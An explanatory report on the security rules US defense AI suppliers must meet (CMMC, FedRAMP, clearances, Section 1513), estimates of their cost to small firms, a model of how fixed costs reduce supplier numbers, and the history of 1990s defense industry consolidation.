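# Security rules, market concentration and safety in military AI

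## What must a firm do before it can sell AI to the military?

The US military buys much of its artificial intelligence from private firms, which must meet security rules before they can sell it. Meeting the rules takes money and time, which raises the questions of whether only a few large suppliers will be able to meet them and whether military AI would be safer if it came only from those few.

The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, buys AI that drafts reports, picks out vehicles in satellite images, plans logistics and helps to choose targets. Its suppliers hold information that other states want. Hackers working for foreign governments target contractors through phishing and badly configured software, and a small supplier can give them a way into a much larger network, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense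 Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Hackers can also steal an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

Military AI has roughly four layers of suppliers. Firms in the bottom layer make the chips and run the cloud, the rented data centers where AI runs. Model developers form the next layer, and a few of them build frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time. Integrators connect a model to military data and networks, and application firms build tools for specific jobs. A single company may work in several layers. A firm that contracts directly with the government is a prime contractor, and it may pass part of the work to subcontractors.

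### From a first contract to sensitive data

Larkfield is an imaginary application firm with forty employees. Its software reads aircraft maintenance records and predicts which parts will fail. Larkfield licenses the model from a larger developer and rents its servers.

Larkfield's first sale is a small trial at an Air Force base. The contract involves federal contract information, which is information the government does not intend to publish, such as delivery schedules. A clause in the general federal purchasing rules requires fifteen basic safeguards for this information. For example, Larkfield must limit who can log in, keep its malware protection up to date and escort visitors. It checks its own compliance, which a well-organized firm can do in a few weeks.

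The base likes the tool and offers the maintenance records of a fighter jet. Many of these are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government may not make public. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts now requires Larkfield to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include two-factor login, staff training, encryption and network monitoring. The clause also requires the firm to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and limits which outside cloud services it may use for the data. A company with only ordinary office systems may need a year to comply.

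The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors have really done this. It has three levels.

| Level | Information it protects | What the firm must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | The 15 basic safeguards | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
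| 3 | CUI in high-priority programs that skilled state hackers target | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from a stricter NIST list | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

Most of the dispute has been over the outside assessor at Level 2. In a self-assessment, Larkfield's own staff check the firm against the list and a senior manager vouches for the result. In a third-party assessment, outsiders read the firm's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. The visit is short compared with the months of preparation.

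Larkfield may be asked to meet Level 2 before it handles any data that requires it. CSIS found that primes and some government buyers have been asking for Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work involves no CUI, because a prime cannot be sure that it will never need to share CUI with them later.

### How the Pentagon built CMMC and then stopped it

Contractors with CUI have had to follow the NIST standard since 2017, but for the eight years before CMMC the government mostly accepted their word that they did. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all of them in violation. Ten firms of one type can't give a failure rate for the whole industry, but the result is unlikely to be chance.

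The Pentagon announced the first version of CMMC in 2019. Contractors objected to its cost and complexity, and officials spent several years on a simpler version with three levels instead of five and more self-assessment. They published it in two parts. The first, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), took effect on 16 December 2024 and set up the scheme to verify security measures that contracts already required. The second, which the Department of Defense (2025) published in September 2025, added the CMMC requirement to contracts, so a firm without the right status could lose the work.

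Private companies do the outside assessments. Each must meet twelve requirements before the Cyber AB, a nonprofit accreditation body under contract with the Pentagon, can authorize it. In January 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) faulted the Pentagon's oversight of this authorization process.

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II, a year later, would have required many firms with CUI to pass an outside assessment before competing for a contract. Level 3 reviews were to start in November 2027, and by November 2028 the scheme would have applied to every contract it was meant to cover.

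On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later steps because, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Officials also told contracting officers to remove the outside assessment from solicitations that were already open. The security duties did not change. Contractors must still protect CUI, meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and accept occasional government inspections. The cloud rules and the duty to report incidents also remain in force, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) noted. For now, Larkfield has to do the same work but is much less likely to have it checked by anyone outside the firm.

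That is a real loss of assurance, given what the inspector general found when contractors vouched for themselves. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already told the Pentagon in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) to deal with outside problems that could delay CMMC, including a possible shortage of assessors. The Cyber AB, which has a stake in the outcome, rejected the charge of bureaucracy and described CMMC as a market-based, industry-led scheme, but it supported reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations by assessors.

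A task force drawn from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House had sixty days to propose what should come next. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish its report but would not name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The task force asked contractors which controls cost the most for the least security, and which commercial products the Pentagon could accept in place of current requirements. It received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She also wanted something more dynamic than an inspection of a firm's security on a single day.

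By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's old problems, Federal News Network reported in *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). No decision to restore or replace the outside assessments appears to have been made by early December.

### The cloud and the network

CMMC covers Larkfield's own computers. The Air Force must also be satisfied with the servers where the software handles its data, and that approval has two parts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for the whole government after an accredited assessor tests them against a long list of controls. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, then adds military requirements and assigns the service an impact level based on how much harm a leak or failure would do.

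Impact level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and for unclassified systems that support national security. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The Pentagon no longer uses levels 1 and 3. A cloud service that starts from nothing has often needed more than a year to win approval, although FedRAMP has been testing a faster route since 2025.

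Larkfield can avoid most of that wait by renting space in a cloud that is already approved at level 4 or 5. It then inherits the provider's guards, locked buildings and network defenses, and has to secure only what it builds on top. This helps a small firm a lot, but it also makes the firm dependent on the few companies that own approved clouds. Larkfield also can't use a model for this customer unless the developer has made it available in an approved cloud.

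The supplier next needs an authorization to operate, the official decision that a system may run on a government network. The supplier documents how the system works and which controls protect it, an assessor tests those controls and lists the remaining weaknesses, and a senior official responsible for the network decides whether to accept the risk. An official who accepts it authorizes the system for a limited period, traditionally up to three years, or sets up continuous monitoring instead. The process commonly takes months and can take more than a year. Another base or service may reuse the evidence, but its own official can still ask for more.

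AI fits this process badly because a large change to a system can reopen the decision, and developers replace their models every few months. If Larkfield moves to a better model, it may have to go back to the official with new tests. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new process with more automation and constant monitoring, partly because the old one was slow.

### Classified work

Suppose the Air Force now wants the tool to read Secret reports on which squadrons are ready to fight. Larkfield needs a facility clearance, which applies to the company rather than a building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines who owns the firm, who controls it and whether foreign investors could influence it. The senior managers must also hold clearances. Larkfield can't apply on its own. A government office or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that Larkfield needs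 access to classified information for a specific piece of work.

The engineers need personnel clearances. The same agency investigates each person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, then decides whether to trust them with classified information. A Secret clearance often takes months and a Top Secret one most of a year, though an interim clearance can let someone start sooner. Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance, which rules out many AI engineers.

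A firm also needs approved storage for any Secret documents and an approved area for any Secret computers. The most sensitive intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to keep out intruders and eavesdroppers, with controlled entry, alarms and soundproofing. Nobody may bring a phone in. The Defense Intelligence Agency inspects and accredits these rooms for most of the Pentagon. Building one and getting it accredited can take a year or more, so small firms often borrow space from the government or a larger contractor.

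The software must also move to a cloud approved for Secret data, on a network cut off from the public internet, and get a new authorization to operate there. The model developer must agree to put a copy of its weights in that cloud. Larkfield can pass every check itself and still lose the sale if the developer refuses.

### Section 1513 and the security of the AI itself

Nearly all of these rules protect government information or the networks that carry it. A model trained on public data may contain no government information, so a thief could copy its weights from the developer's servers without touching any CUI. Someone could also poison the training data so that the model misbehaves later, and a check of logins and encryption at Larkfield would probably not detect the tampering.

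Section 1513 of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then to make contractors follow it. The section covers source code, model weights, training data, the methods behind the system and the software used to evaluate it. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

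The duty applies to any firm with "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI. This includes model developers, cloud companies and application firms that deal with the Pentagon directly. A developer that only licenses its model to Larkfield has no such agreement, so on a plain reading it falls outside the definition. The Pentagon could still cover that developer by making Larkfield pass the requirements on to it, as prime contractors now do with CMMC.

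The strictest rules apply to the most capable systems, which the best-equipped hackers would most want. Contractors must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its classified and other most sensitive networks. For less capable systems, the law calls for requirements that fit the technology and the firm's role, so a company that hosts model weights need not follow the same rules as one that builds an interface.

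The framework must, as far as feasible, extend the Pentagon's existing schemes, including CMMC. Seven months after Congress set this requirement, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments, so it is now unclear what kind of checking the AI rules would be attached to.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security gained against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to consider the effects on national security and American technological leadership. This test does not mention competition or small firms. Officials could count the loss of suppliers as a drawback for the Pentagon, but the law does not require them to.

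Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked for a plan with milestones and for a progress report by 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The neighboring Section 1512, which covers the Pentagon's own conduct, orders a department-wide policy for securing and governing AI, and a review due on 31 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either date, and neither the progress report nor the review appears to be public. CMMC began, according to the same article, with a provision in the defense law for fiscal year 2020, and it did not reach contracts until November 2025.

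## Why do compliance costs weigh more on small firms?

Larkfield has to write an incident plan, train its staff and monitor its network whether it sells the Air Force one license or fifty. The cost of this work is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the amount sold. A large contractor pays it too, but out of far more revenue. How much this matters depends on the size of the cost, and the government's two estimates for CMMC Level 2 differ by a factor of almost six.

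### Two estimates for Level 2

In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated that a small firm's first outside assessment would cost $101,752, and that the total over a certificate's three years would be $104,670. Only $31,234 of that is the assessor's fee. About $45,800 goes to an outside IT provider that helps the firm prepare and supports it during the visit, and most of the rest is the cost of a director's time.

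A larger firm pays $112,345 for the first assessment, only about 10% more than a small firm. Its assessor charges $52,056 because there is more to inspect, but the rest of the work costs about $60,300, compared with $70,500 for the small firm. The Pentagon assumed that the larger firm has IT specialists on its payroll at $36 to $97 an hour, while the small firm hires a provider at $260 an hour. At Level 1, where firms assess themselves, the small firm pays more each year, $5,977 compared with $4,042.

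The Pentagon estimated only the cost of proving compliance, assuming that a firm already meets all 110 requirements and passes on the first attempt. It reasoned that an older contract clause already required those controls, and its chief information officer gives contractors the same answer in a published FAQ. But CSIS pointed out that the omitted costs can exceed the cost of the assessment. A firm may need new login tools, encryption and a separate network for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and then has to pay every year for licenses, cloud hosting, monitoring and security staff.

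This is a fair account of what CMMC added. A contractor that signed the older clause had already promised to have those controls, so it can't reasonably blame the inspection for their cost. But a newcomer like Larkfield, which had no CUI before the Air Force offered it the fighter jet records, had made no such promise, so nearly all of the spending is new. When it decides whether to take that work, it has to consider the total cost.

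The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, gave figures for total compliance costs in its news release welcoming the suspension of Phase II. SBA (2026) wrote that costs "can reach" about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The agency attributed the figures to its own analysis but published no method, sample or breakdown.

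The SBA's estimate may be based on what contractors told the agency. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), an independent office that represents small firms in rulemaking, invited them to an online roundtable on 12 March 2026 and asked what certification had cost them. The SBA does not appear to have said whether it used their answers in its estimate. If it did, the estimate may be too high, because the firms with the highest costs had the most reason to attend. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm that took part in the SBA's talks with industry, repeated the figures without explaining them and wrongly described them as the cost of assessment.

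Even people who sell compliance services have been wary of the number. Overwatch Tools's *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026) stressed that it is an upper bound and that many small contractors spend far less. Fractional CISO's *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses* (2026) suggested that the SBA may have inflated it, but offered no other figure.

The SBA's two totals are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's figures. Moving from self-assessment to an outside assessment adds $205,200 by the SBA's totals and about $67,500 by the Pentagon's figures. Practice assessments, extra consultants or rising fees might explain some of the gap, but nobody outside the SBA can check without a breakdown of its totals.

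The best counter-evidence comes from an interested party, the Cyber AB. It told the Pentagon in August 2026 that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses and that most of them met the same standard themselves. About 2,000 defense contractors had also earned a Level 2 certificate since early 2025. Small firms can therefore meet the standard, but this is weaker evidence about the typical small supplier, because the assessment firms are security specialists and the count of certified contractors leaves out firms that gave up. The Cyber AB also listed the main expenses of its own preparation, including an outside IT provider, Microsoft's cloud service for government work and a practice assessment, but it redacted the amounts.

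A newcomer that needs an outside assessment would therefore pay at least about $102,000 and at most $594,000. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) argued that the official estimates miss how widely costs vary in practice. Much of the variation comes from scope. A firm that handles CUI on every laptop has to secure them all, while one that confines it to an enclave, a small separate network, has to secure only that network. The SBA Office of Advocacy complained in its *Comment Letter CMMC Program Proposed Rule* (2024) that the Pentagon had not clearly explained how to set up an enclave.

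Even with outside assessments suspended, a small firm could still face about two-thirds of the original total by the SBA's own figures.

None of these estimates covers the cloud or classified work. The GAO found in *Cloud Security* (2024) that cost estimates for a FedRAMP authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Larkfield rents space in an approved cloud, so it pays for the approval through higher rent. The government charges nothing for a facility clearance, but the firm still has to appoint and train a cleared security officer, run a program to detect insider threats and pay engineers while they wait for clearances. There seems to be no public estimate of what this costs a small software company.

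### The same bill on different sales

A cost of $594,000 spread over the three years of a certificate is about $198,000 a year. That is 9.9% of sales for a firm that sells $2 million a year to the Pentagon and 0.1% for a firm that sells $200 million. If the small firm earns a 10% margin, compliance takes nearly all of it.

This calculation uses the highest estimate and assumes that a large firm pays no more than a small one. The second assumption can't be right, because a firm with a hundred times the sales has more computers, more offices and more people to train. The table changes both assumptions and shows the yearly cost, averaged over three years, as a share of defense sales.

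| Cost estimate | Firm with $2 million in defense sales | Firm with $200 million in defense sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Level 2 outside assessment only | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| SBA, Level 2 total, same bill for both firms | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| SBA, Level 2 total, large firm pays ten times as much | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Pentagon, Level 3 controls and assessment | 70% | 5.6% |

The last row is the most useful check because the Pentagon did count the cost of the Level 3 controls, which were new and so could not be attributed to an older rule. It expected a small firm to spend $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year afterwards, and a larger firm to spend $21.1 million and then $4.12 million a year. The larger firm pays about eight times as much, so the cost is far from fixed. But its sales in this example are a hundred times as high, so the small firm's burden relative to sales is still about twelve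 times heavier.

A firm with $2 million in sales would be unlikely to spend 70% of that on Level 3. It would stay out of the market or sell itself to a company that already had the certificate. The Pentagon could face this problem because it expected 45 small firms and only five larger ones to seek Level 3 in the second year of its original schedule.

Compliance costs weigh more on small firms because total compliance costs don't rise in step with sales. Some costs, such as software licenses for each employee, rise as a firm grows, but others, such as written policies and the director's hours, hardly change. Small firms also pay more per hour for expertise, as the Pentagon's rates show.

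A firm can try to recover compliance costs by charging more. If every bidder faces the same cost per dollar of sales, prices rise and the Pentagon pays. But a small firm that needs to charge 9.9% more can't do so when competing against a large firm that needs only 0.1% more. It has to accept a lower profit or find work where no large firm is bidding.

The burden depends on a firm's defense sales, because the firm has to recover the cost of a certificate from military work if its other customers don't ask for one. A large commercial software company with one small Pentagon contract therefore faces much the same calculation as Larkfield. It can afford the certificate more easily, but it may decide that the contract isn't worth the trouble.

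### From heavier costs to fewer firms

A standard result in economics links fixed costs to the number of firms a market can support. Suppose n identical firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and buyers spend a total of S a year on the product whatever its price. Each firm then has sales of S/n and keeps a fraction 1/n of them as profit before fixed costs, which comes to S/n². Additional rivals reduce this profit by lowering both the firm's sales and its margin.

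New firms keep entering as long as that profit covers the yearly fixed cost, F. Entry stops when S/n² = F, which gives

n = √(S/F)

In a market worth $20 million a year where each firm has fixed costs of $0.2 million, the formula gives √(20/0.2), or 10 firms, each with $2 million in sales. Adding $0.2 million a year in compliance costs, roughly the SBA's ceiling for Level 2, doubles fixed costs to $0.4 million and reduces the number of firms to 7. Adding $1.8 million instead raises fixed costs to $2 million and leaves only 3 firms.

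The HHI, the usual index of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. It rises from 1,000 with ten equal firms to about 1,430 with seven and 3,330 with three. In this model the markup also grows as rivals leave, so the buyer pays about 5% more with seven firms than with ten, and 35% more with three.

The number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of fixed costs, so those costs must quadruple to halve the number of suppliers. Market growth has the opposite effect, and if the market grows as fast as compliance costs, the number of firms stays the same.

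The formula assumes that all firms have the same costs and sell the same product, that the buyer's budget does not respond to price, that firms do not collude, and that any firm that could make a profit enters. Defense contracting violates several of these assumptions. The Pentagon often awards a whole contract to one winner, which makes competition fiercer than the formula assumes, so the market supports fewer firms. Differences between products have the opposite effect, because a firm with a specialty can survive alongside larger ones.

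The formula's more important simplification is that it treats all firms as identical, so compliance costs reduce the number of suppliers without favoring any of them. In the table above, these costs fall hardest on firms with few sales, so small firms would probably leave first. *Impact of CMMC options for DIB contractors*, a consultancy paper, predicted that suppliers would split into tiers according to how much compliance they could afford, with large contractors and well-funded technology companies at the top. This forecast is consistent with the table, but there is little evidence that CMMC itself has driven firms out. The SBA reported that many firms had left or considered leaving defense work but gave no count. According to SC Media, critics who answered the Pentagon's request for comments complained of a disproportionate effect on smaller firms, but their complaints are better evidence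 of dissatisfaction than of firms leaving.

### Why the first contract is the hardest

Larkfield has to pay for compliance before it earns any revenue from a contract. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) requires a firm to have its CMMC status only at award, but preparation takes too long for a firm to wait until after bidding to start. One commenter asked the Pentagon to give new bidders more time, and it replied that its policy did not allow for a delay.

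A firm that scores at least 80% in its Level 2 assessment, and has only certain kinds of gaps, can win a contract on a conditional status and has 180 days to fix those gaps. Purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. Neither provision helps Larkfield much, because it still has most of the work to do and its product is a tool adapted to military maintenance records.

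Suppose the fighter jet contract is worth $2 million a year for three years and would earn Larkfield a 10% profit, or $600,000 in all, before compliance costs. If Larkfield must first spend the $594,000 the SBA estimates, it roughly breaks even when it is certain to win. With a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected profit before compliance is $150,000, so bidding would lose money on average. If compliance costs only $102,000, as the Pentagon estimates, the same bid is worth making. The gap between the two estimates is therefore large enough to determine whether a newcomer bids.

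A rival that already holds a certificate does not face this choice. The Pentagon records a firm's status in a central database and does not check it again for each contract, so one assessment covers all the firm's bids for three years. The rival's next bid therefore adds almost nothing to its compliance costs. Larkfield could also spread its cost over many bids if it expected to bid often, but it would have to finance several bids before it won anything.

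Incumbents can also find it easier to recover compliance costs. CSIS reported that during the rulemaking, contractors asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of repeat assessments, and that the Pentagon declined. A firm with a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government pays allowable expenses, may still be able to charge the government for some of its security spending. A firm on fixed-price contracts has to build the expense into future bids, and a newcomer has neither kind of contract.

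A shortage of assessors would make firms wait for certification as well as pay for it. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, and by August 2026 the Cyber AB reported more than 110 organizations and 1,100 assessors. The Pentagon told contractors that the assessment fee would depend partly on the supply of assessors. The GAO warned that the Pentagon could issue waivers if there were too few assessors, but that this would not solve the underlying problem and might defeat the purpose of the scheme. If outside assessments return, firms that already hold certificates can keep winning contracts while newcomers wait to be assessed.

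### What happened in other industries

There has been no clean test in the defense industry so far, because the Pentagon suspended CMMC before most outside assessments became compulsory. Other industries have had costly rules for longer.

The closest match to the newcomer's problem is in the cement industry. Cement is expensive to ship, so each region depends on a few plants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act brought stricter emissions rules and new procedures for certifying plants. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), Stephen Ryan used data on US plants from before and after the law to model firms' decisions to enter, expand or close. He found that the amendments significantly raised the cost of opening a plant. Ryan estimated that the resulting drop in entry and competition left buyers and producers worse off by a combined $810 million to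 $3.2 billion.

Ryan also found that existing plants gain from the rule in his model, because it protects them from new competitors. The usual way of costing a rule shows them losing, because it adds up compliance spending and holds the number of firms constant. Ryan's dollar figures deserve caution, since they depend on the model and on attributing the change after 1990 to the law. The mechanism is the same as Larkfield's, in that a cost of entering the market protects the firms already in it.

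Rules can also concentrate a market by changing which suppliers customers choose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, exposes websites to penalties over the personal data that their outside technology vendors handle. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors, measured by a version of the HHI, rose by 17%. Much of the increase came from growth in the relative share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

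Prime contractors that demand Level 2 from subcontractors with no CUI act like those websites. Because the buyer bears the risk of a supplier's failure, it chooses suppliers that look safe, regardless of what compliance costs those suppliers.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels. Concentration stayed higher among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely, suggesting that concentration rises with enforcement. A similar rebound after a strict CMMC regime would probably be slower. Websites could take a dropped vendor back within days, but a machine shop that lets its security staff go and leaves defense work can't return so quickly.

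Compliance costs do not always weigh most heavily on small firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated the share of firms' wage bills spent on complying with regulations of all kinds. They combined government data on jobs and wages at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share was 1.34%. It rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

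A likely explanation for the peak at 500 employees is that many US laws exempt small employers, and inspectors visit them less often. A firm of 500 is too large for the exemptions but too small to spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of employees. The peak may lie at a smaller size, though, because a study of wages counts only a firm's own staff, and small firms buy much of their compliance from outsiders. In the Pentagon's estimate for Level 2, only about a quarter of a small firm's compliance costs are for its own people's time, compared with more than half of a larger firm's, so a study of wages would miss most of the small firm's spending.

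CMMC gives small firms less relief than many of those laws do, because a supplier with forty employees has to meet the same Level 2 requirements as one with forty thousand.

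## Did regulation cause the defense industry to consolidate?

The US defense industry consolidated in the 1990s, long before CMMC existed. The number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to five (Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman), according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). Contractors were already working under purchasing rules that few commercial firms face, so it is reasonable to suspect that those rules contributed.

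### From 51 prime contractors to five

The mergers followed the end of the Cold War. According to Margaret Mullins's *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), the defense budget peaked in 1985, fell by 17% under George H. W. Bush and fell by almost another 8% in real terms in fiscal year 1994. Mullins is a Vanderbilt University researcher who once advised the deputy secretary of defense.

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the big contractors to dinner. Perry showed the 20 to 25 executives a graph with more companies than the smaller budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the others to combine. Norman Augustine, who attended as head of Martin Marietta, later named the evening the "Last Supper". The Pentagon would not arrange mergers, but it offered to reimburse some of the restructuring costs afterwards.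 This policy, which ended in 1998, became known as "payoffs for layoffs" because restructuring meant firing people.

In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) used a database of corporate deals to date the four large mergers that followed. Northrop bought Grumman in May 1994, and Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined in March 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, the Pentagon's largest contractor in 1990, and Raytheon acquired Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. The five largest contractors received 21.7% of Pentagon contract dollars in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. By 1998 the industry was more concentrated than at any time in the previous 50 years, according to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998).

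The Pentagon's own count of suppliers shows how much the choice narrowed for particular weapons.

| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | Suppliers in 1998 | Suppliers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The 2020 column needs some caution. The Pentagon still listed Hughes as a satellite supplier, although Boeing had bought that business in 2000. It also left out SpaceX, perhaps because part of its rocket is reusable, even though the Air Force had approved SpaceX in 2015 to launch military satellites.

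The fall from 51 to 5 also describes only the top of the industry. *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions* (Greenfield and Brady, 2008) used Pentagon contract records to follow firms of different ranks. The share of the top four rose from 18.5% in 1990 to 28.1% in 1999, while the combined share of the top 100 fell for much of the decade. The largest firms gained share mostly from the large and mid-sized contractors just below them.

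### Budgets, encouragement and finance

The usual explanation for the consolidation is falling demand. A weapons program takes years to move from design to production, and the Pentagon starts few new ones at a time. A company that loses a competition may have to keep its designers and factory idle until the next one, and when budgets shrink there may not be another. The Pentagon's 2022 report cited a study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year during spending downturns, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the spending growth that followed the attacks of September 2001.

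But Greenfield and Brady pointed out that earlier sharp cuts in defense budgets set off no comparable wave of mergers. Budget cuts alone therefore do not explain the consolidation of the 1990s.

Mullins argued that the condition of the industry caused the consolidation, and that the mergers would have happened without the dinner. In the 1980s American manufacturers were losing commercial customers to foreign competitors, and Ronald Reagan's military buildup hid the damage by replacing the lost sales with Pentagon orders. Shipyards had also lost a federal subsidy that covered half of their cost disadvantage against foreign yards, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93% of their work. The military share of aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985. Corporate raiders added to the strain. Lockheed and Martin Marietta both fought off takeover attempts, which left them with more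 debt and more dependent on defense.

Smaller suppliers were already disappearing before the 1993 dinner. Mullins cited a 1989 CSIS estimate that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, when defense spending was mostly rising. A year before the dinner, Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told executives that mergers were inevitable. Martin Marietta agreed in November 1992 to buy General Electric's aerospace division.

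This is a convincing account of why the industry was fragile, but it explains the timing of the consolidation less well. Carril and Duggan found that the top five contractors' share stayed roughly flat for nine years, then began to rise quickly in 1994, the year after the dinner. The pressures of the 1980s reduced the number of smaller contractors without increasing the top five's share.

Greenfield and Brady tried to separate the causes statistically. They modeled the top four firms' share of contract dollars in each year from 1962 to 2006 as

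share = a + b₁(last year's share) + b₂(last year's defense budget) + b₃(Pentagon policy) + b₄(mergers in the whole economy) + b₅(trend)

The policy term equals 1 for 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was encouraging mergers, and 0 in every other year. Smaller budgets and more mergers elsewhere in the economy were both associated with a larger share for the top four firms, but the effects were modest and met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Under these estimates, a lasting budget cut of $100 billion a year, in 2000 dollars, would raise the top four's share by about 0.9 percentage points the next year and about two points eventually. The share actually rose by 9.6 points between 1990 and 1999.

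The policy term was not statistically significant. The estimate was an extra 0.8 points a year, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The data include only five years of encouragement, so they are consistent with either no effect or a large one.

Brady and Greenfield (2010), in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*, took another approach and looked for structural breaks, the dates at which a series of figures starts to behave differently. They found breaks in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly when the wider economy and its merger activity were changing. They concluded that economy-wide forces drove the consolidation, largely independently of Pentagon policy, and Mullins cited their study to support her own argument. But the budget cuts, the dinner and a nationwide merger boom all came within a few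 years of one another, so matching dates can't fully separate their effects.

Companies probably would have wanted to merge without Perry's encouragement, but they also needed the government to let them. Mullins accepted that the Pentagon's policy may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid warranted antitrust challenges. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, opposed a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned it. The top four's share then stayed roughly level until 2003. If the government had objected in 1994, it could probably have kept more of the large contractors separate, although it might have had to pay for their idle factories.

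### Was there a new rule in 1994?

If a new rule set off the mergers, it should have arrived shortly before the top firms' share began to rise. The main changes in purchasing law around that time loosened the rules. Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act in 1994 and the Federal Acquisition Reform Act in 1996 to give officials more discretion and to make small purchases and commercial products easier to buy. The most important change was a simpler procedure for contracts under $100,000. Carril and Duggan calculated that such contracts made up only 0.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars, so the change was too small to have had much effect on the largest firms.

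The Pentagon was also cutting its requirements. In June 1994 Perry, by then defense secretary, ordered the department to use commercial standards instead of military-only ones wherever feasible. In February 1995 it stopped applying its main quality-control specification to new systems. Lockheed and Martin Marietta completed their merger the following month.

Older rules could still have contributed. The 1962 Truth in Negotiations Act requires contractors to justify their prices with certified cost data, and separate standards govern how they allocate their costs. A firm that could easily cover the overhead of compliance in 1985 might have struggled to do so with the lower budgets of 1995. Perry urged the companies to combine partly to save on overhead, which includes compliance staff.

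The formula for the number of firms a market can support, n = √(S/F), gives a sense of how much compliance costs could explain. If spending on tactical missiles had halved while each firm's fixed costs stayed the same, the formula would predict a fall from 13 suppliers to about nine. For the number to fall to the actual three, each firm's fixed costs would also have had to rise more than ninefold. Contractors' own estimates of what federal rules added to their costs in the 1990s were below 20%. The formula is crude, especially for a market where a few contracts decide who survives, but compliance costs were too small to explain the rest of the fall.

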